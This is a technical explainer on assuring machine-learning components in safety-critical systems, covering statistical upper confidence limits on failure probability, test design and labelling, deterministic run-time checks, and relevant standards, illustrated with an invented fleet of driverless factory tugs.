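# Statistical confidence limits and deterministic checkpoints for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

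## What has to be shown, and the two tools for showing it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure its users or the public, damage the environment or cause some other catastrophe. Examples include reactor shutdown systems, ventilators, anti-lock brakes and automatic train protection. Nobody can make such a system perfectly safe, so engineers work to a tolerable risk, meaning a combined frequency and severity of harm that society accepts in the given context. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as having a risk below that level.

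Engineers now want to use machine learning in safety-critical systems, largely because it does things that conventional programs do badly, such as recognising a person in a camera image. Developers fit the behaviour of a learned component to data instead of writing it from a specification. The people responsible for the system still have to show that the risk is tolerable. They do so in an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system meets its safety claims. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require one.

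### The claim, in terms of an example

A hypothetical factory uses a fleet of driverless tugs to haul carts. On each tug, a neural network called the detector searches the camera image for people. The fleet meets 1,000 people in its path each year, and the factory's owner will accept at most one missed person in ten years. Each tug also has a laser range sensor, and a short conventional program that reads this sensor can brake the tug regardless of the detector's output. The laser measures only distance, so the tug needs the camera to distinguish a person from a pallet.

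Each person in the path is a demand, meaning one occasion on which the component must act correctly. The component fails when it does not provide the required service, which here means that the detector does not report a person in the path. A false alarm that halts the tug for a shadow does not count as a failure in this sense. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates reliability from safety for this reason, since frequent harmless errors make a system less reliable without making it dangerous. The invented fleet meets 10,000 demands in ten years, so the owner's requirement amounts to a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, where this probability is the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from operation.

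Other systems act continuously. A controller that holds an aircraft level has no separate demands to count, so engineers state its failure rate per hour. The tug requirement could also be stated this way, since 0.1 misses a year is about one miss per 88,000 calendar hours for the whole fleet. But converting between this rate and a failure probability per demand requires an estimate of how many people the tugs meet. If twice as many people start walking the aisles, the yearly number of misses may double even though the failure probability per demand stays the same.

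The National Academies report compares an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on the ImageNet benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion expected of critical subsystems under safety standards. The comparison is rough because ImageNet errors are counted per picture, whereas functional-safety engineers usually state rates that low per hour. Still, converting the units seems unlikely to close a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude.

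A failure probability belongs to a component and its use together. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Write P(x) for the chance that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand is then a sum over all possible demands:

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Zhao gives the formula in essentially this form, and so does Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, which uses the example of a learned sign detector in an aircraft's emergency braking system. F depends on the detector and P on the factory. Suppose the detector on the invented tugs misses everyone who is crouching and nobody else. In a factory where 1 in 2,000 encounters is with a crouching person, p is 1 in 2,000, which is five times the target. In a factory where the figure is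 1 in 50,000, the same detector meets the target comfortably. Determining F for each test also requires some way to decide whether the output was right, which engineers call the test oracle. For the tugs, the oracle would probably be a person labelling recorded images, who can make mistakes.

The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years on average. As an illustration, Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

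The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which the makers intend the system to operate. For the invented tugs, it might be indoors, on a dry floor, with the lights on. The domain sets which conditions are allowed, and the profile gives how often each occurs, so the inputs can change a good deal without the system leaving its domain. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a component meets in use differ from those on which it was trained or tested. The National Academies report gives three causes. The training data may have gaps, the data may come from a simulation that differs from the real world, or the mix of cases may change so that rare ones become common, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

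That report measures shift against the training data, but whether a measured failure rate applies in operation depends on how well the test data match operational data. Even if a detector receives many inputs in service that were absent from its training data, the measured rate still holds if the testers sampled from that same service.

### Why understanding the design is not enough here

Engineers assure conventional software largely by understanding it. They write down what the program must do, derive the code from that, and check each piece of code against the requirement it serves. Civil aviation relies on this so heavily that its software guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities, as Pai explains. Aircraft makers allocate numerical safety objectives to hardware only. For software they follow a development process whose rigour rises with the severity of what a failure could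 cause, and the purpose of the process is to find and correct mistakes. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International state the principle behind it in a short position paper. Conventional software can earn trust "because we know exactly how it works", write Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, and testing is not enough without that knowledge. (Testing alone also takes an infeasible number of trials once the target rate is very low.)

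For a learned component, the chain from requirement to code fails at the start because nobody can write the requirement down completely. The specification is a set of training examples, which the National Academies report calls always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Paterson and colleagues count more than six million values in a single high-definition camera frame, and nobody knows how to write "there is a car in the image" as a condition on those values.

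Reading the finished network does not help much either. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce the errors on the training examples, and a reviewer cannot inspect the result for gaps. The same report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A reviewer would probably reject a line of code containing that rule, but a network has no such line to find. Formal methods can prove a network robust to certain small changes in its input, but they cover only a narrow class of changes and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

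### A limit and a checkpoint

One of the two main tools engineers have is an upper confidence limit on the probability that the component fails on inputs like those tested. Testers draw demands from the operational profile, run the component on them, count the failures, and compute the limit from the count. They do not need to know how the network works internally.

A deterministic checkpoint is used to show that certain outcomes cannot occur while its assumptions hold. It is a conventionally programmed check at a fixed point in the system that applies a fixed rule and passes, blocks or overrides the learned component's output. When the check fails, a simpler action or controller takes over as a fallback. On the invented tug, the rule might be to brake as soon as the laser detects anything in the path at the tug's stopping distance plus a margin. The tug will then stop before reaching an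 obstacle, whatever the neural network computed, if the laser works, the brakes deliver their rated force, and the obstacle is stationary and first comes into view beyond that distance.

With an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, a miss could still happen tomorrow, and the limit can't be used to predict who will be missed. The laser rule excludes a whole class of collisions, but it doesn't measure how often the floor is wet or how often somebody steps out from behind a rack too close for the tug to stop.

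"Deterministic checkpoint" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. Engineers more often write "monitor", "guard" or "safety monitor", and they call the wider practice run-time assurance. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, traces one line of this work to the Simplex architecture and identifies safety filters in control engineering and "shielding" in reinforcement learning as close relatives. According to the draft, the approach is attractive because the safety argument rests on the check, so developers can retrain or replace the learned part without redoing the argument. The draft adds that this holds only under certain conditions, which a widely used way of certifying such systems violates.

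The advantage of a deterministic checkpoint is that somebody wrote its rule to a specification, and others can read and verify it. Determinism alone does not set it apart from a neural network, because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and Pai observes that a neural network does too once its training has ended. The network also repeats its errors, so an image that produced a miss once will produce one every time. Determinism also guarantees little for a camera system, because a frame with millions of values is very unlikely to repeat exactly.

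A deterministic component either fails on a given input or does not. Zhao argues that its failure probability describes the uncertainty of the assessor, who does not know which inputs trigger failures and cannot foresee which inputs will come.

### What 95 percent confidence means

An upper confidence limit is a value computed from test data by a method whose results fall below the true failure probability in at most a stated share of repetitions, such as 5 percent. If the same detector went through many separate test campaigns, each with fresh demands from the same factory, each campaign would yield its own limit. At 95 percent confidence, no more than one in twenty of those limits would be too low.

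Suppose the one campaign somebody actually ran gives a limit of 1 in 10,000. That limit and the true failure probability are both fixed numbers, so the limit is either high enough or it is not. The 95 percent describes the procedure before anybody sees the data, so it is not the probability that the true value lies below 1 in 10,000. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this misreading the fundamental confidence fallacy. The mistake is widespread. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Ferrill and colleagues presented a version of it in 1999 as the correct interpretation.

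A usable confidence limit needs a procedure that responds to the evidence as well as having the right long-run record. Suppose an engineer ignores the test data and rolls a twenty-sided die, reporting an upper limit on the failure probability of 1 for nineteen of the faces and 0 for the other. For any detector that ever fails, this is a valid 95 percent procedure, because the limit is too low only one time in twenty. But nobody who had just rolled the face for 0 would claim to be 95 percent sure that the detector never fails.

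Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, offered them as a basis for decisions, not as statements of belief. Having computed an interval, he wrote, we "*decide* to behave as if we actually knew" that it contains the true value. With a good procedure, that decision is rarely wrong. For the tugs, we can safely conclude that either the detector's failure probability is below the limit or the test campaign was one of the rare ones for which the procedure gives a wrong limit. To state a probability that the detector meets its target, an assessor must use Bayesian statistics, which combines the test results with a judgement made before the test.

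The 5 percent covers only bad luck in sampling. Zhao lists what it leaves out: a test profile that differs from operation biases the estimate, oracle errors make the estimate look more precise than it is, and a change to the system or its surroundings can invalidate it. Dependence between tests is easy to overlook. Two thousand frames of one worker crossing one aisle carry far less information than 2,000 separate encounters.

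### How much trust to place in the learned component

The choice between these tools reflects a broader disagreement about where assurance effort should go. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two perspectives with a spectrum between them. The trustworthiness perspective seeks to assure the learned component itself, through better data, training and evidence about its behaviour. From the dependability perspective, engineers should trust the component as little as possible. They treat it as a black box that will sometimes be wrong, and surround it with guards whose workings they understand.

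Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) favour the dependability approach. They call trying to make AI trustworthy "intrinsically difficult" and say it typically yields little credible assurance. They argue this from general engineering principles, without measurements comparing the two approaches.

Paterson and colleagues are closer to the trustworthiness end. Their method, AMLAS, builds a safety case for the learned component in six stages, from the scope of the claim through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment. But it starts from the hazards of the whole system, and they hold that one can make a safety claim about a learned component only in the context of the system around it. The two camps therefore differ less in practice than their labels suggest.

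The dependability perspective also has a difficulty, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. A guard has to perceive the world too, which is hard without machine learning, so the guard may itself contain a learned component. The invented tug avoids this problem because its rule depends only on distance. If the owner wanted the tug to brake for people but push gently past hanging plastic curtains, the guard would have to recognise people, and somebody would again have to say how often it failed to do so.

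## Setting the failure target and designing the test

Before testers can compute a confidence limit, someone has to decide how low it must be, what counts as one demand, which version of the component to test, where the demands will come from and who will judge the output. Mistakes in these decisions rarely show in the final number, because the calculation still produces a limit when the data are bad.

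### From tolerable harm to a target

The tug target of 1 in 10,000 is one permitted miss divided by the 10,000 demands in ten years, which makes "one miss in ten years" a long-run average. If misses are independent, a detector that exactly meets the target still has about a 26 percent chance of missing two or more people in a particular decade. Keeping that chance at or below 5 percent requires a target of about 1 in 28,000 and almost three times as many test demands.

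Aviation regulators reached their much smaller number in a similar way. They started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave one per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that a large aeroplane has about a hundred possible system failures that would be catastrophic. Dividing the total equally among them gives each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

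A component's target also depends on the protection around it. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was allowed a failure probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per demand because the reactor had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system. *Letter to the Editor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) says this goal was modest enough to demonstrate with high confidence through statistical testing. The tug target of 1 in 10,000 applies to the detector alone and assumes no protection from the laser brake.

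Engineers sometimes assign software a failure rate without evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, uses an example to show how this can misdirect their work. A system fails if part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. The failure rate of B is 1 in 100 and that of C is 1 in 100,000. If engineers give A an implausibly low rate such as 10⁻³¹, nearly all the risk appears to come from C, so they will work on C first. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for A, then A and B fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, assuming independence. That is ten times the rate for C, so the engineers will have worked on the wrong part first.

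### One demand and one version

The usual confidence limits assume a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two possible outcomes and the same failure probability each time. Salako and Zhao (2022) observe that engineers often make this assumption because it is mathematically convenient. Whether it holds depends largely on how the testers define a trial. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) asks that each trial have a given starting state, an input that triggers the component, and an outcome that is either success or failure.

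On the invented tug, a demand might start when a person is in the path and within 15 metres. It might end when the person leaves the path or comes within the tug's stopping distance, and the detector succeeds if it reports the person before then. Without that deadline, a detector that first detected somebody one metre ahead would pass. The testers also need a rule for people who first step into view inside the stopping distance. The testers may reasonably exclude these people, since the tug could not stop in time anyway, but then the limit doesn't cover them and the assurance case has to deal with them separately.

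The testers then freeze the component, which for the detector means the network's weights, the score above which it reports a person, the image processing that runs before it, the camera and the processor. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that a reliability claim is valid only for the tested version running on the tested hardware. They add that 10,000 hours without a failure is very different evidence from 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs, even though neither program has a known defect at the end.

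Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives two reasons why extrapolating the improvement from past repairs works badly as evidence for critical systems. First, the gains shrink, because frequent faults tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds. Second, and more seriously, the last repair may have introduced a new fault, and developers can't tell from the earlier history how bad that fault is. Littlewood's conservative answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests since the repair. This seems even more appropriate for a neural network, since retraining it on a few missed people can change its behaviour on everybody else.

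### Where the demands come from

In statistical testing, test cases are generated at random with the same probabilities as in actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) write in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, prepared for the European Space Agency, that only this kind of testing directly supports reliability estimates. For the tugs, the simplest approach is to record real operation on randomly chosen tugs and shifts and keep every encounter.

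Testers are often tempted to record whatever data is easiest to get, which can bias the measured failure probability. Suppose the hypothetical detector misses 1 person in 50,000 by day and 1 in 2,500 at night, and a fifth of all encounters happen at night. Its overall failure probability is then about 1 in 10,400, which just meets the target. A team that records only during office hours will measure close to 1 in 50,000, and a larger sample will only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. Using volunteers who know about the test and walk upright down the middle of the aisle would also make the detector look safer than it is.

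A less obvious bias arises when the detector's output affects which test data are saved. Many systems save a recording only when something triggers it. If the trigger is a report from the detector, every person the detector missed is absent from the data, and the measured failure probability is zero. The recording therefore has to run continuously or start on a signal that doesn't depend on the detector, such as the laser.

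The testers must also know everything that affects the output. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Tests run only with good satellite reception would not have revealed this dependence. For a camera system, hidden inputs might be the automatic exposure setting or dirt on the lens.

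The testers should fix the number of demands and the rules for excluding any of them before they see results. Consider a detector that misses 1 person in 5,000, twice the permitted rate. The tug target requires roughly 30,000 demands without a failure at 95 percent confidence, and over that many demands this detector would miss about six people on average. Once the results are known, somebody can usually find a reason to call each miss unrepresentative, such as that the person was carrying a ladder or standing in steam from a valve. If the team removes those six misses but keeps the successes recorded under similar conditions, a detector that fails its target will appear to have a perfect record. To prevent this, the people who apply the exclusion rules should also not know whether the detector was right.

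### Judging the output

Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection, meaning that the testers find every failure and record no false ones. Human labellers can't achieve this. If they mislabelled one encounter in every 1,000, a test of 30,000 encounters would contain about 30 wrong labels, whereas a detector that exactly met the failure target would miss only about three.

The direction of labelling errors matters more than their number. If a labeller mistakes a coat on a hook for a person and the detector correctly ignores it, the team records a miss that never happened. This makes the detector seem worse than it is, but checking the recording again will usually correct the error. If the labeller overlooks a real person whom the detector also overlooked, the miss goes unrecorded and nobody has a reason to check. The labeller and the detector are likely to overlook the same people,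 such as somebody in dark clothes crouching beside a rack. Two labellers who work separately and don't see the detector's output would catch some of these cases. For the errors that remain, the 1997 guidelines include a procedure to account for imperfect oracles.

### When an intervention erases the outcome

Labelling becomes harder when the right output depends on what would have happened next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, work through the case of a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor receives a proposed manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. Under a rule that the assessors write in advance, intervening is correct if the manoeuvre would have violated a stated safety condition. Salako and Muhammad illustrate the labelling with a short synthetic log, in which the distance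 is to the relevant object ahead:

| Entry | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor's output | Correct output | Basis of label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | allow | allow | factual | correct |
| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | intervene | intervene | counterfactual | correct |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | intervene | intervene | counterfactual | correct |
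| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | intervene | allow | counterfactual | false alarm |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | allow | allow | factual | correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | allow | intervene | factual | miss |

In entry 422 the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, and later recordings showed that the manoeuvre broke the safety condition. This label is factual because the analysts could observe what happened. In entry 420 the monitor intervened by braking. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so the analysts have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. This gives a counterfactual label, which here classifies the intervention as a false alarm.

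Salako and Muhammad cite two examples of such reconstructions. Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated runs and replayed them with the monitor switched on. Schwall and colleagues worked from public-road data and also modelled how other road users might have reacted. Both approaches depend on a model of events that never took place. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the labels may not be definitive, but they leave this uncertainty out of their statistics.

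The assessors then keep only the entries from the conditions they want to make a claim about. They exclude entry 418 because the car was going slightly faster than the chosen range of 10 to 15 metres per second. Salako and Muhammad suppose that the full log contains 50,000 entries from the chosen conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. They count the two kinds of failure separately because a combined total of four can lead to overconfident claims later.

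Two misses in 50,000 log entries give a failure probability of 1 in 25,000 per entry, but the entries include every occasion on which the monitor had nothing to do. If only 500 of them had called for an intervention (an invented number), the monitor would have missed 1 danger in 250. Salako and Muhammad define their probabilities per classification, so their count is consistent, but an assessor who compared it with a target stated per dangerous event would greatly underestimate the monitor's failure probability. The rows in the log also appear to come from a single approach to one object, with the distance shrinking from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, and Salako and Muhammad concede that treating successive entries as independent is at best an approximation.

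The tug test avoids most of the counterfactual difficulty because it depends on whether a person was in the path, which the recording shows whatever the tug did next. The exception is when the laser brake, which acts at the stopping distance plus a margin, stops the tug while the detector still has a moment left to report the person. It is then impossible to know whether the detector would have reported them in time. Dropping these encounters would remove the people the detector was slowest to notice, so the cautious choice is to count each encounter as a miss.

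### Whether software has a failure rate at all

All of this assumes a measurable failure probability, which Daniels and Tudor deny exists for most software. They point out that programs do not corrode or suffer fatigue, and they reject the assumption that the chance of success is the same on every run. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail the following day. They also object that the simple model does not account for clustered defects. In one numerical library, about 80 percent of the components had no defects, so finding one defect in a component is a reason to expect more there.

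The opposing view accepts that a program that fails on an input will always fail on that input. Littlewood argues that the failures are still random from the user's point of view, because it is uncertain when such an input will next arrive. Ladkin and Littlewood make this precise by combining a fixed program with a probability distribution over its inputs, which gives the same sum that defined p for the tug detector.

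Ladkin answers each example. Resetting the program's memory before each trial removes the counter problem. He argues that the date is an input to the leap-year program, so four years of past dates are not a sample of future dates and would not have made a competent statistician confident. He sees no connection between clustered defects and the validity of the model. Littlewood and Strigini, in their 2022 letter, also call the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake. They agree that the Bernoulli model does not fit every system but consider it reasonable for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands. Daniels and Tudor concede that it may suit an interlock that keeps no memory between runs. The disagreement is mainly about how often real software meets the model's conditions.

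A frozen neural network meets some of them fairly well. If the tug detector processes one image at a time, with fixed weights and nothing carried over, its output depends only on the current image and the counter objection does not apply. A detector that tracks people across frames keeps a memory. Ladkin and Littlewood would then treat the sequence of images since the last reset as a single input, which works if the tug clears the tracker between encounters. If it never does, one encounter can affect the next, and Daniels and Tudor's objection has some merit.

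Their objection about the environment is much stronger for a network than for a reactor trip. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves insist that the future input distribution must be identical to the tested one, "not merely similar". Two samples of camera images can come from the same distribution without sharing any images, so the fact that images hardly ever repeat exactly is not a problem by itself. But nobody can list everything that affects the images in a factory, from the season to the colour of the new overalls, so nobody can verify that the distribution has stayed the same.

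A network's failures cluster around kinds of input, such as crouching people, rather than in modules of code. Ladkin is right that clustered defects don't invalidate the statistical model. A random sample from operation still gives an unbiased estimate, because crouching people appear in it as often as they do in the factory. Clustered demands can invalidate the model, though. If a crew of electricians spends a week working on their knees, the difficult demands arrive together and the trials are no longer independent.

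Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal methods and better requirements instead. (Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes a formal-verification tool.) They cite a record of nearly 30 years in which nobody attributed the loss of a passenger aircraft to software that was developed under the aviation guidelines and failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a loose statistical argument. The argument also doesn't transfer to the tug detector, because nobody can write complete requirements for it. Without a measured failure probability, the owner would have very little evidence about the detector.

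### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards are divided in the same way. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508 (2010 edition), has four integrity levels for safety functions, each with a numerical range. A target of one failure in 10,000 demands lies on the boundary between levels 3 and 4. However, that scale applies only to functions needed no more than once a year. The invented fleet meets 1,000 people a year, so its owner would have to use the scale in failures per hour. The Commission recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at level 4. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that developers can follow recommended development methods instead of showing that the software meets the reliability its level implies.

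RTCA, the US body that publishes the aviation software guidelines DO-178C, refuses to derive failure rates from software levels. Daniels and Tudor quote its explanation that the available methods for predicting reliability from development data "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". These methods use measures such as program structure and defect detection rates, which are a different kind of evidence from random tests on operational inputs.

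For road vehicles, Salako and Muhammad describe ISO/PAS 8800 as guidance for building safety claims about AI components, which extends the existing automotive standards. They describe UL 4600 as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind such claims.

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly preparing an aviation standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page gives a target date of 31 December 2026. A manufacturer that plans to rely on the standard should check whether a final edition exists. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is non-binding guidance.

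General AI law does not define acceptable risk quantitatively either. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find no such definition in the EU AI Act, the US NIST risk management framework or the Council of Europe's AI convention. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

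Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and that developers then be required to show statistically that their systems meet it. Their precedent, aviation's failure probability of one in a billion per hour, is weaker than they suggest, because that figure applies to aircraft functions and RTCA declines to assign such rates to software. Still, the proposal would have a publicly accountable body choose the acceptable risk. At present, the owner of a factory like the one in the invented example would have to choose the number and defend it in the assurance case.

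## Computing an upper limit from test results

Suppose the tug team has frozen the detector, sampled encounters from the factory, labelled them and found no misses. The true failure probability p may still be well above zero, because a poor detector can pass a test by luck. To find an upper limit, the team works out how high p would have to be for a test with no misses to be very unlikely.

### A test with no failures

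If demands are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The assessors choose the share of wrong limits they will accept, written α, and solve for the p at which a clean test has exactly that chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

This p is the upper limit, and the confidence is 1 − α. A detector with a higher failure probability would have had less than an α chance of a clean test, so a clean test gives too low a limit in at most that share of campaigns. Solving for n gives the size of the test:

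n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000 and α = 0.05, the tug team needs 29,956 demands without a miss. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. This gives the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit at about 3/n after n demands without a failure. At 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the tug team needs 46,050 demands.

The confidence level is separate from the target, though the two are easy to confuse. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which computes limits for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the confidence level controls the statistical uncertainty, and the threshold on the failure probability expresses how much risk the user tolerates. The paper mentions a threshold of 0.05, or 95 percent reliability, which 45 trials without a failure would be enough to show at 90 percent confidence. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent makes the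 tug test about 50 percent longer, while a target ten times stricter makes it ten times as long.

A failure-free test run is weak evidence if it is only as long as the average gap between failures. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the mean number of demands up to the first failure is 1/p, which is 10,000 for a detector exactly at the tug target. Such a detector has a 37 percent chance of handling 10,000 demands without a miss, and one that misses twice as many people still has a 14 percent chance.

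### Allowing for failures

The exact binomial limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works for any number of failures. If the detector failed on k of n demands, the limit is the p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is α:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i demands out of n. When k is zero, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains. Statistical software computes the limit directly as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

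A team that only wants to know whether the detector passes can skip the limit. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which concerns models that answer only some of their inputs, sets out the equivalence. The limit is at or below the target exactly when the chance of k or fewer failures, calculated at the target itself, is α or less. Putting a guess at the true failure probability into the same sum gives the chance of passing before anybody runs the test. For the tug detector at 95 percent confidence, the results are:

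| Misses allowed | Demands needed | Chance of passing if p is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if p is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,437 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 62,956 | 39% | 97% |

In every row, a detector exactly at the target has a 5 percent chance of passing. The shortest test rejects about a quarter of detectors that are ten times better than required, so a team with a good detector may prefer a longer test. The team has to choose the length before it sees any results.

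Daniels and Tudor write that the mathematical models require a test without failures, and that testers who observe a failure must start again. That is true of the zero-failure formula but not of the exact binomial limit. If the testers leave the detector unchanged after a miss, they can count the miss and continue the test to its planned length. One miss in 47,437 demands supports the same limit as none in 29,956.

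Many programs report a two-sided 95 percent interval, which puts half of the 5 percent error probability at each end, so the upper end is a 97.5 percent limit. After 30,000 demands without a failure, that limit is about 1 in 8,130, while the one-sided 95 percent limit is 1 in 10,015. If the team used the two-sided interval, it would wrongly conclude that the detector had missed its target.

The lower end of such an interval is zero after any test with no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a major limitation, because getting a lower limit above zero requires an extremely large sample when failures are rare. The tug's owner needs only the upper limit, but a test with no failures still can't distinguish a detector that barely meets the target from one that never fails.

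Approximate formulas are risky at such low failure probabilities. The usual textbook interval adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed failure rate. After a clean test both are zero, so the upper limit is zero too. Wilson's interval gives an upper limit above zero but can still be too narrow. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers Clopper–Pearson for this reason, since it guarantees coverage, although its intervals are wider. With Wilson's formula, the tug detector would pass after 27,053 clean demands, but a detector with a failure probability exactly at the target would have a 6.7 percent chance of passing, not 5 percent.

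### Failures per hour

For a system that acts continuously, engineers replace the n demands with T hours of operation and p with a constant failure rate λ. The chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so the 95 percent limit after a clean test is about 3/T. With k failures, the limit is the λ that satisfies the Poisson version of the binomial sum:

Σ e^(−λT) · (λT)ⁱ / i! = α, summed from i = 0 to k

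At 95 percent confidence, λT is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. Dividing these numbers by the target rate gives the hours needed. For a target of one miss per ten years (87,660 hours), the tug fleet would have to run for about 262,600 hours, or 30 years, without a miss. The fleet would meet 29,956 people in that time.

The Poisson formula depends on the total hours and not on how the testers accumulate them. Running one copy of a program for a million hours counts the same as running a million copies for an hour each. Daniels and Tudor object that the million short runs give no confidence that the program will work for two hours. They are right about any fault that develops with running time, such as memory that slowly fills up. If the tugs run for ten hours between restarts, the test should consist of whole ten-hour runs.

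### The table in IEC 61508

Part 7 of IEC 61508 applies the zero-failure formula in its Annex D, an informative annex that engineers often consult when they want to rely on a program's past operation. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the annex's table from the 2010 edition. The version below keeps their numbers and shows only the strict end of each integrity level's range:

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands, 99% | Clean demands, 95% | Failure rate per hour | Clean hours, 99% | Clean hours, 95% |
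|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10³ | 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 10⁻² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10² | 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |

Every entry except one is 3 or 4.6 divided by the failure probability or rate in its row. The 99 percent entry for hours at level 1 should be 4.6 × 10⁶. The printed figure of 460,000 hours is lower than the 95 percent entry, although higher confidence requires more hours. Running 460,000 hours without a failure supports a rate of one in a million per hour with only 37 percent confidence. The error could be in the standard or in the copy, so anyone who relies on that row should recalculate it.

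Ladkin and Littlewood give similar tables with numbers ten times smaller. Level 4 covers failure probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. For this level, the annex lists 300,000 clean demands at 95 percent confidence, whereas Ladkin and Littlewood list 30,000, which is enough to show that the failure probability is below the upper edge of 10⁻⁴. Both calculations are correct, but the annex requires evidence that the probability is below the lower edge of 10⁻⁵.

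This difference can determine whether the evidence is sufficient. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system at level 3 and has logs of about 100 million hours in which one function never failed. They consider this far more than the reliability condition requires, since the requirement in their table is 30 million hours at 95 percent confidence. In the annex, the requirement is 300 million hours, which the client does not meet. An assurance case should therefore state the claimed failure probability as well as the level.

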